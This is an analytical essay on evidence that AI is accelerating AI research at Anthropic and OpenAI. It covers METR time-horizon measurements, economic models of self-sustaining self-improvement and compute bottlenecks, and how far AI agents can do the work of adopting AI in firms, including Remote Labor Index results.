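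Other tests measured the research itself. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original program is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the size of any one gain, and the result for Mythos Preview doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

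In a more ambitious experiment, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study how well a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They devised every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

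Anthropic tried to test judgement more directly using 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's actual choice. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, gave the better answer 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

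Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so neither figure means that Claude has better judgement than they do. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been good, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Researchers don't know in advance whether their next step will be a good one. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence that the models are improving, although with 129 cases each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

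Anthropic later published a chart that sorted its work into levels of automation. In September 2026, the share at Level 5, the highest, was still 0%. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the company's internal data, in which Claude leads research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as the earlier ones, which is generous because people usually hand over the easiest work first.

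### OpenAI's research intern and its failures

OpenAI reported similar changes in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published on 6 September 2026. The company said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. However, it cautioned that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as these measures, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

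OpenAI published a second account, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. It separates inputs, such as how much researchers use agents, from outputs, such as experiments and scores on a capability index. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running a model after training). Some researchers used up to $23,000 of computing power a day on coding agents.

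These results are consistent with the claim about an intern, since a system can complete *some* tasks that take days while failing half of those that take hours. But they make the claim much less impressive, because a manager who has to check all the work, without knowing which half is wrong, saves far less time than "intern" might suggest.

### Time horizons and tasks that need judgement

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. If a model succeeds on most one-hour tasks, half of the four-hour tasks and few that take ten hours, its horizon is about four hours, though the model itself might finish a four-hour task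 in minutes.

In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated the measure with harder tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold under the earlier trend of doubling every seven months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people tested.

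The update also included tasks with no simple answer key. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both skills matter for automating research, because a laboratory has to decide what to measure before it can optimise anything, and has to recognise a bad argument for an experiment before paying to run it.

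In the CRUX study, Kapoor and colleagues tested frontier agents on open-ended AI research, which is closer to a researcher's whole job. They report that the agents produced papers, but that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected them. Agents easily beat two researchers in Anthropic's supervision experiment, but they had a fixed problem and a score to raise, whereas the CRUX agents had to produce research that experts found worthwhile. The reviewers' verdict dates from July 2026, so it may not hold for current models.

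The way developers train models probably explains much of this gap. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and developers reward the ones that work, which is much easier when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and warned that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's estimate of doubled progress has the same limitation, because AECI covers well-specified tasks.

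AI time horizons are also much longer on benchmark tasks than in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success and found that benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours. Naam's ratio for that date implies that OpenAI's internal figure was only about 12 minutes.

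Part of the gap probably comes from the tasks. Benchmark designers choose problems that somebody has already solved and describe them clearly, whereas employees give agents vague and sometimes impossible requests. The benchmark figure is still a poor forecast of research, because research also consists largely of vague requests. However, the ratios compare levels of performance rather than trends, and a benchmark can overstate what agents do at work while correctly showing that they are improving.

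### From delegated tasks to faster progress

In a September 2026 note about Anthropic's automation chart, Narayanan warned against equating six things: task delegation, task automation, process automation, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. For example, a researcher who asks an agent to write a program for an experiment has *delegated* a task. If the agent finishes without help, it has *automated* the task. To automate the *process*, the agent would have to choose the experiment, run it and act on the result without people. Progress is *faster* only if better models then arrive sooner. *Recursive self-improvement* requires those models to build their successors, and an *intelligence explosion* requires that loop to speed up until AI far surpasses people.

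Each step can fail even if the previous one succeeds. An agent might automate every programming task while researchers still wait a week for computers to run the experiment. It might also let a team test ten ideas instead of one, but none of the ideas may be good. Narayanan reads Level 5 in Anthropic's chart as full autonomy within a single task, which would leave people to do the hard-to-specify work between tasks.

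The figures from Anthropic measure different points along this chain. They also cover different periods, so the table can't show how much any one quantity has grown.

| What the figure measures | Size | Date | How Anthropic or METR obtained it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code added per engineer per day | 8 times | Second quarter of 2026, compared with 2024 | Company records |
| Output of research staff with AI, compared with no AI | 4 times | March 2026 | Median estimate of 130 employees |
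| Speed of staff at their own work | 12 times | October 2026 | Informal polls on Slack, a messaging service |
| Pace of model improvement | About 2 times | Since October 2025 | METR's judgement, based partly on AECI |

Employees answered the Slack polls with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Still, a factor of 12 for individual work is compatible with a factor of 2 for progress, as Cotra shows by working backwards from the doubled pace.

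Suppose a laboratory's models improve by 10 points a year, with 5 points from larger training runs and 5 from better algorithms. If training runs keep growing at the same rate, doubling progress to 20 points requires 15 from algorithms, three times as many as before. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would need to be roughly two to three times faster. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and research compute matter equally, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold increase takes four to nine times as much labour. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates that it takes about ten times as much labour, with wide uncertainty.

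That calculation assumes that research compute didn't grow faster than before. If Anthropic had three times as much as it would have had on the earlier trend, as Tadepalli's argument would suggest, then three times as much labour would be enough to triple progress on algorithms, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra's figure of ten and Tadepalli's lower share for AI therefore both depend on how quickly Anthropic's research compute has grown, and Anthropic could settle much of the disagreement by publishing that information.

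Estimates based on the amount of code written are even less certain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. For illustration, if coding and all other work mattered equally, eight times as much code would multiply output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa assumes that new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. AI systems can easily write long programs, so extra lines are weaker evidence of extra work than they used to be.

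People's estimates of their own productivity also depend on what they think the question means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a demanding interpretation of Anthropic's figure of 4, in which AI helps as much as letting every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, including time spent thinking and in meetings. The post describes this as very unlikely for the models of the time. In a separate survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the *value* of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. The two measures can differ because someone who finishes a minor task in a third of the time may not have produced much of importance.

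Narayanan also doubts the later steps in the chain. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship products only moderately faster, and it's unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan argues that science as a whole has slowed by most measures even as individual scientists have become more productive. AI could make this worse if scientists use similar models and their ideas converge.

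METR's assessment, published about six weeks later, counts against the strongest version of that scepticism. At one company, models have improved faster while tasks have been heavily automated, and METR thinks the automation mostly caused the faster improvement. But automating research and speeding it up are still distinct. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described early signs that it soon might. Progress has therefore sped up before the process was fully automated, whereas a simple chain would put full automation first. If AI helps researchers mainly by running many more of the experiments they choose, progress may also have sped up without any improvement in judgement.

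### Questions to ask about a claimed speed-up

When a company announces that AI has made its research five times faster, the meaning of the claim depends on what increased fivefold. Lines of code or hours of agent work may measure how much AI the company uses rather than how much it has gained. The number of experiments per week is a closer measure of research progress, but it can rise without producing better models.

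The estimated speedup depends just as much on the baseline. Comparing this year's research with last year's gives a different answer from comparing it with the same work done without AI, and an unusually slow starting year makes almost any later year look fast. A company that compares its unreleased models with its competitors' public ones will also seem to be moving faster than it is.

Hiring researchers and adding computing power can also speed up a company's research, so readers need to know how much of each the company added, with separate computing figures for experiments and training. If the company attributes a share of the gain to AI, it should explain how it estimated that share and say whether its own staff agree. Asking staff how much time AI saves them is a poor substitute for such an estimate, as METR's trial of programmers showed.

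A result from tasks with checkable answers can support a forecast of better coding agents, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI will soon choose research directions. Reliability also matters because a system that succeeds half the time still needs somebody to find the failures. METR's estimate is more credible than a staff poll because METR controlled its own conclusions and could have contradicted Anthropic, but the public still has to trust METR's reading of evidence that Anthropic withheld.

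The pace of model improvement is the figure to use when forecasting adoption, because it determines how quickly the ceiling M can rise as AI becomes able to do more work. Anthropic's engineers could write eight times as much code without adding any potential users, unless that code leads to a model that people outside the company have a new reason to adopt.

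## Whether faster AI research feeds on itself and reaches users

If AI has helped Anthropic double its pace of improvement, the pace could now stay at its new level, and the ceiling M would rise faster than before but at a steady rate. Or each better model could bring the next one sooner, and M would rise faster every year. Even then, most people and firms would gain nothing until the better models reached them.

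The term recursive self-improvement doesn't distinguish these possibilities well, because some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI development, while others reserve it for a loop that runs without people or makes growth faster than exponential (METR, 2026). In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask instead about *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without more human researchers, training compute or other outside inputs.

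### The condition for a self-sustaining loop

Most analyses adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general. Let A be software efficiency, meaning the amount of AI work that a fixed set of chips can do, and let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra research effort helps at any one time. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

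Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles as well. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth therefore speeds up only if r = λ/β is above 1. The ratio r, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is below 1, AI still improves itself, but each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last.

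A small difference in β can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Consider two cases in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months. With β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before, so the formula diverges (A becomes infinite) after about seven and a half years. With β = 0.75, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last. After three years, software efficiency has risen about 170-fold in the accelerating case and 29-fold in the slowing one.

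It would be hard to tell these cases apart early on. After one year, the doubling time is 5.2 months in the accelerating case and 7.3 months in the slowing one. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected for the software behind leading models range from a 2.5-fold to a 10-fold improvement a year, which correspond to doubling times of about 9 and 3.6 months. The estimates therefore differ from each other by more than the two cases do. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues more generally that a loop can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates, and that progress can also be rapid without such a loop.

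*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a much faster case. Its authors include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. It uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress would become ten times as fast as today's within about a year and a half of full automation.

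That result depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers immediately more than doubles progress, which Jones's model normally rules out. With the same r but λ = 0.6, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years. r determines whether growth accelerates, and the gap between λ and β determines how quickly.

In Chan and colleagues' example, the formula also reaches infinity less than two months after the tenfold speed-up. Nobody seems to expect this to happen literally. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that the curve could come close to vertical only if the time needed to go once around the loop shrank towards zero. If every new generation of AI needed a three-month training run, there could be only four generations a year, however large each improvement was. Capabilities could still rise extremely fast under that limit.

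### Published estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research input has grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI efficiency has been doubling about 1.33 times a year while research staff at leading laboratories doubled 1.24 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 1.07. Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates, including those of Ege Erdil and colleagues, and of Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden for the research organisation Forethought. Ho and Whitfill (2025) provide two more in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI.

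| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mainly the computing power that language models need to reach a fixed test score |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |

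Most of the central values are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. Epoch AI used 1.25 for software in GATE, based on Erdil and colleagues' results across several fields. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviewed the same research and called the evidence inconclusive.

The five estimates aren't independent, because they rely on overlapping data and nearly the same equation, and a few researchers have co-written several of the papers in this literature. The estimates' shared weaknesses may matter more than the intervals. For language models, Ho and Whitfill counted papers on natural language processing as the research input, but those models also use ideas from computer vision, so the count misses some of the effort. When they measured staff and computing power at OpenAI instead, their figures implied an r of just under 1.

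Estimates of r may be too high or too low. All the data come from years when laboratories were also adding chips very quickly, and some software improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. On fixed hardware, r would therefore probably be lower than the historical estimates. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which have been a large part of recent progress. It's also doubtful that an equation economists tested on economies growing by a few percent a year applies to a research workforce that might grow a hundredfold.

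### How strong the loop is now

In the simple equation, a better AI researcher is equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could match a leading AI researcher, and splits progress into two parts. *Efficiency* is how much research a chip can do on tasks AI has already learned. *Capability* is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace of research, whereas improving capability alone leaves the same number of AI researchers to cover more and more tasks.

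Returns to both capability and efficiency must exceed 1 for the loop to sustain itself. Tadepalli puts capability returns at 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns at 1.07, so efficiency is the likelier bottleneck. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, and the model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. The capability figure assumes that the lengths of METR's benchmark tasks are representative of real research, which is doubtful. The most useful result may be that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model combined. Laboratories could measure and publish that rate.

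Without assuming that AI does all the research, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points. At 15% a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

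The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true value may be well below 9%. But 9% is an average over a period when coding agents improved greatly, and the latest points may have added more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is much larger. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he argued that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' scale, that would mean AI had multiplied research productivity by only about 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 points. That figure isn't absurd, because research productivity also depends on experiments, which AI coding help may barely change. Most of the difference between Naam's conclusion and theirs could therefore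 depend on how much one trusts the staff survey.

Naam also argued that progress showed no signs of runaway acceleration and that just keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, which weakens any claim that progress hasn't accelerated at all. It doesn't refute Naam's main argument, because a company can double its pace with AI's help while each further gain still depends on more staff and chips.

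A loop that can't sustain itself still adds to progress. Suppose it has 60% of the strength needed to sustain itself, as the ratio of 9% to 15% suggests. An outside improvement of 1% then leads to a further 0.6%, then another 0.36%, and the total approaches 2.5%. On Naam's estimate, the total would be only 1.1 to 1.25%. The difference matters for a five-year forecast, even if neither case leads to explosive growth.

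Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the debate should centre on this threshold. Smith, who had published Naam's article, expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects with or without an explosion. Smith's doubt is largely justified for adoption forecasts, since M can keep rising while laboratories add chips and staff. The threshold matters most to a forecaster who expects those additions to slow.

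### Experiments need computing power

The most serious objection to a self-sustaining loop is that researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. A million AI researchers sharing the chips that a thousand people use today might spend most of their time waiting for results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments.

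Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter. They estimate that laboratories spend about two thirds of their research money on computing power, and assume that research effort depends on computing power and labour in the same proportions:

research effort = (experimental compute)^(2/3) × (labour)^(1/3)

With compute fixed, doubling research effort then takes eight times as much labour. Acceleration therefore requires r/3 > 1, so r must exceed 3. The central estimates above are all well below 3.

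The formula assumes that extra labour can always make up for some missing compute. But *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) found that the data support very different answers depending on the model. In the main model, labour substitutes for compute easily, and a shortage of compute need not stop the loop. In an alternative model, where experiments must grow with the largest training runs, labour can hardly replace compute. Choosing between the models requires knowing how large an experiment has to be, and laboratories publish little about this.

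One reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but this holds only if small experiments remain informative. If a laboratory can test ideas on a small model of fixed ability, doubling software efficiency lets it run twice as many tests on the same chips. But suppose a useful test needs a tenth of the computing power of the main training run. The laboratory will use its efficiency gains to train a better main model with all the available power, so each test will still take a tenth of that power.

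Researchers already use small training runs to predict the performance of much larger ones, and AI systems might improve those predictions or choose experiments more carefully. However, some ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and nobody knows how much better the predictions can get.

Software progress could speed up greatly even if compute is a bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard formula in which labour and compute are only moderately hard to substitute for each other. Under that assumption, unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30 times. If substitution is much harder, the limit could be close to the present pace.

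AI could also help design and manufacture chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes these as further feedback loops, which would start more slowly than the software loop but could continue after it had stalled. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

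Slow adoption would weaken the economic loop, which depends on customers. The software loop could run without them, so it would be the quickest way for AI capability to grow faster than its use.

### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development, but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. He gives three reasons in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026).

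Lambert thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best researchers make many ideas work together, and users don't always find a model with a better score more productive. Current evidence partly supports this. METR's staff rejected all the AI evaluations that models designed, although agents did very well in experiments where they had a score to raise. Cunningham and colleagues add that gains may come in spurts. For example, if software uses half of a chip's potential, improving it can at most double its speed.

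But narrow automation may be enough to keep the software loop going if it covers most of the tasks that make AI software more efficient. The models' other abilities might then lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "narrow" acceleration and consider it more likely in the near term than a broad one. For adoption, whether the acceleration is narrow or broad could matter more than whether there is an explosion. A laboratory might have models that are extremely good at optimising AI code and mathematics while its customers are still waiting for one that can handle an insurance claim without supervision.

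Lambert also argues that extra agents bring diminishing returns. A researcher may manage three or four agents well, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Researchers could use more agents if agents directed other agents, as some already do to a limited extent. Lambert's point about similarity is harder to answer. Ten thousand copies of one model lack the varied educations and careers of ten thousand people, so they tend to propose the same ideas. The returns equation allows for duplicated effort through λ, but the historical estimates come from human researchers. If copies duplicate more of each other's work than people do, λ and therefore r will be lower once AI does the research.

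Finally, people decide which projects get scarce chips, and they won't let an AI system control billions of dollars of computing power without supervision. Lambert doesn't consider this a large source of friction. The friction may lessen if AI systems build a good record of choosing experiments, though some managers will want to keep control anyway.

Doubled progress at one company is consistent with Lambert's forecast. Lambert expected a huge step in 2026 as laboratories used AI to collect the easy gains, and warned that the start of an S-curve looks exponential. If Lambert is right, the pace should level off as those gains run out. A further doubling over the next year or two, without a matching rise in staff and chips, would be strong evidence against the forecast.

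### AI laboratories as the first adopters

Laboratories have usually adopted their own AI systems before anyone else could. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work done by its AI with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Anthropic says its employees wrote nearly everything by hand until 2023, copied short pieces of code from chatbots until 2025, and then let agents edit whole files.

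AI laboratories have adopted their own models far faster than Mansfield's railroads switched to diesel. As the AI Futures Project argued, laboratories face few of the usual obstacles to adoption. Their work is already digital, computers can check much of it, and staff can alter a model that fails instead of waiting for an outside supplier. A laboratory that falls behind may also lose its best customers and researchers, which gives it an unusually strong reason to adopt quickly.

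The possible scale is also unusual. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI cost as much to run as current models. They divide the amount of text the chips could produce in a day by the amount a model produces on a task that takes a person a working day. The result measures hours of labour and doesn't show how many good ideas that labour would produce.

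Faster progress in laboratories could leave other organisations further behind even if they adopted AI as quickly as before. Suppose a hospital takes two years to approve and install a system. Today, the model it switches on is two years behind the newest one. If laboratories improved their models ten times as fast, the gap would equal twenty years of progress at today's pace. The hospital's patients might still be better off, because even the older model would be a great improvement on what the hospital had.

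### What better models change for adopters

Some of the gains reach customers as lower prices. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the decline. Lower prices make new uses worthwhile, especially those that need a lot of AI work, such as checking every page of a firm's contracts instead of a sample.

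For many firms, though, the model is only a small part of the cost. Suppose a clinic spends $10,000 a year on running a model, $50,000 on checking its work, and $40,000 on connecting it to patient records and training staff. If the model's price falls tenfold, the clinic saves $9,000, or 9% of the total. If greater reliability halves the checking, the clinic saves $25,000. Reliability gains could therefore change adoption substantially even if efficiency gains alone would leave it much as it was.

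| Improvement | What it can change | What it leaves unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower price | More uses become worth paying for | The cost of training staff and changing procedures |
| Higher reliability | Staff check less, and AI can take on tasks where mistakes are expensive | Who pays for a mistake, and the need to show outsiders that mistakes are rare |
| Less integration work | Firms need fewer hours from engineers for each installation | Permission to use records, legal requirements for human approval, and the need for physical equipment |

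Missing abilities also limit how much a cheaper or faster model can help. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits how productive they are at work, even though he expects superintelligence by 2030. For example, a new employee learns which customers need a phone call, but somebody has to write this down for a model that can't learn on the job. Research that gave models this ability could increase adoption more than another large fall in price.

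Proving that a model is reliable can also take longer as it improves. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, an insurer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. For less than once in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 trials. If a new model replaces the old one every few months, the insurer may have to start again before finishing, unless it accepts evidence from earlier versions.

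Rapid improvement can give buyers a reason to wait. A firm that expects a much better model within months may not want to rebuild its procedures around the current one. Waiting makes less sense if the firm can swap models without repeating that work, or if the new model can do most of the installation itself.

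## Whether AI agents can do the work of adoption

Factory owners had to hire engineers and builders to rearrange their plants around electric motors. An AI agent might do some of the equivalent work itself, since installing software involves a lot of reading, programming and asking people questions. If agents can take over most of this work, each new generation of models should reduce the human labour needed per installation, and integration should speed up even if potential adopters become no easier to persuade.

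### The "drop-in worker" claim

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls the most convenient form of such a system a "drop-in remote worker", because a company could take it on much as it would a new employee. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* makes the more general argument that firms had to restructure jobs to suit earlier technologies, but AI may be flexible enough to adapt to the job.

The comparison leaves out work that firms did long ago. A company can take on an accountant with little preparation because it already has employment contracts, staff accounts with suitable permissions, and managers who know roughly what a junior accountant can do. A firm adopting an agent with the same abilities would have no rules about which files the agent may open or who is responsible for a wrong tax return.

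Agents also differ from employees in ways that create new work. *Integrating AI Agents into Companies* (2024) points out that a model with the right context can finish a day's project in minutes but lacks some of the context people have. Suppose an agent drafts 40 contracts in a morning and the firm's only lawyer can review five a day. Reviewing them all will take eight days, so the firm has to redesign its review process before it gains much from the agent's speed.

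A worker can try a chatbot alone, even without the IT department's approval. But in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, the economist Kevin Bryan (2025) argues that the most valuable uses of agents require changes to an organisation's "architecture", meaning relatively fixed things such as its contracts, its managers' skills and the laws it operates under. He therefore expects the benefits of agents to lag behind their technical ability, perhaps by many years.

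Bryan also ranks the challenges of deploying an agent. The easiest is explaining the task, followed by making sure the agent tries to do it. Getting good results once the agent deals with other people and agents is harder, and getting it the information and help it needs from them is harder still. The hardest is getting partners, vendors, customers and regulators to permit it to act. Only the two easiest challenges are essentially technical, so those are the ones a better model helps with most directly.

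### Which steps agents can now perform

Adoption inside a firm involves at least five kinds of work, and agents can contribute something to each.

| Step | What an agent can contribute | What still takes people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connecting systems | Write connecting software, or operate existing programs directly | Granting access and deciding what the agent may change |
| Recording unwritten knowledge | Read old files and question staff | Telling it what the files leave out |
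| Redesigning workflows | Draft new procedures and carry out parts of them | Agreeing to the change |
| Checking output | Run tests and compare documents | Judging work that has no clear test |
| Assigning responsibility | Keep a record of what it did | Answering for mistakes |

The evidence that agents can do this work is strongest for connecting systems. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the company's newest public model scored 89.3% on part of OSWorld, a test of operating a computer. An agent that can use ordinary programs doesn't always need custom software to link it to them. Agents have become fairly good at using office software, but they still fail about half the time on a separate test of business workflows. Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% on that test, up from 31.4% for Fable 5.1, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%.

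Unwritten knowledge is harder to collect, only partly because of limits in the agent's ability. Bryan notes that workers may hide information from an agent whose choices affect their careers. An experienced buyer who knows which supplier always delivers late has little reason to tell this to a system that might take over the buyer's job. An agent with better interviewing skills would learn more from the buyer, but the firm could probably learn even more by promising that the job was safe.

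Redesign also depends on finding the bottleneck in a workflow. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AI often speeds up steps that earlier technology had already made fast, while regulation or other outside constraints keep the bottleneck in place. They add that in legal services, competition can turn higher productivity into an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many pages, neither gains much and the judge has more to read.

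How much people take part in checking seems to depend partly on the product. Anthropic used a five-point scale to rate how much its models decided for themselves, and Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than sessions in its chat and office products. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating the same tasks more fully, and a gap remained when the products used the same model. Firms might therefore be able to hand over more work without waiting for a better model.

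But users stayed closely involved in the work of better-paid occupations. In Anthropic's chat and office products, conversations about this work had 1.53 times as many turns as conversations about work in the lowest-paid third of occupations, and Claude produced more text in each turn. A drop-in worker would need less of its manager's attention as it took on more of the work, but in these products users were more involved where Claude did more.

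### The Remote Labor Index

The most direct test of whether agents can do a whole job is *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. It contains 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on freelance platforms. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

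Each agent receives the written brief and the input files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026 Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Most of that increase came with a single release, since Fable 5.1 had scored 17.9%. The other leading models in Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%. The 2025 result was therefore a poor guide to how much remote work agents could do about a year later.

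An increase of this size can change whether an agent is worth using. Suppose a client gives an 11.5-hour project to an agent, spends an hour checking the result, and pays a freelancer to start again if it fails. At a 2.5% success rate, the project takes an average of 12.2 hours of human work, which is more than if the client had hired the freelancer at the start. At 41.3%, it takes 7.8 hours, a saving of about a third. The break-even success rate is just under 9%, if the agent itself costs little and the client catches every failure.

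Failures may become harder to catch as agents improve. In 2025, evaluators found corrupted files in 18% of submissions, incomplete work in 36% and poor quality in 46%. Anyone can see that a file won't open, but it takes an architect to notice that a neat floor plan doesn't match the sketch. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less often as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest that more experienced evaluators and longer reviews could help.

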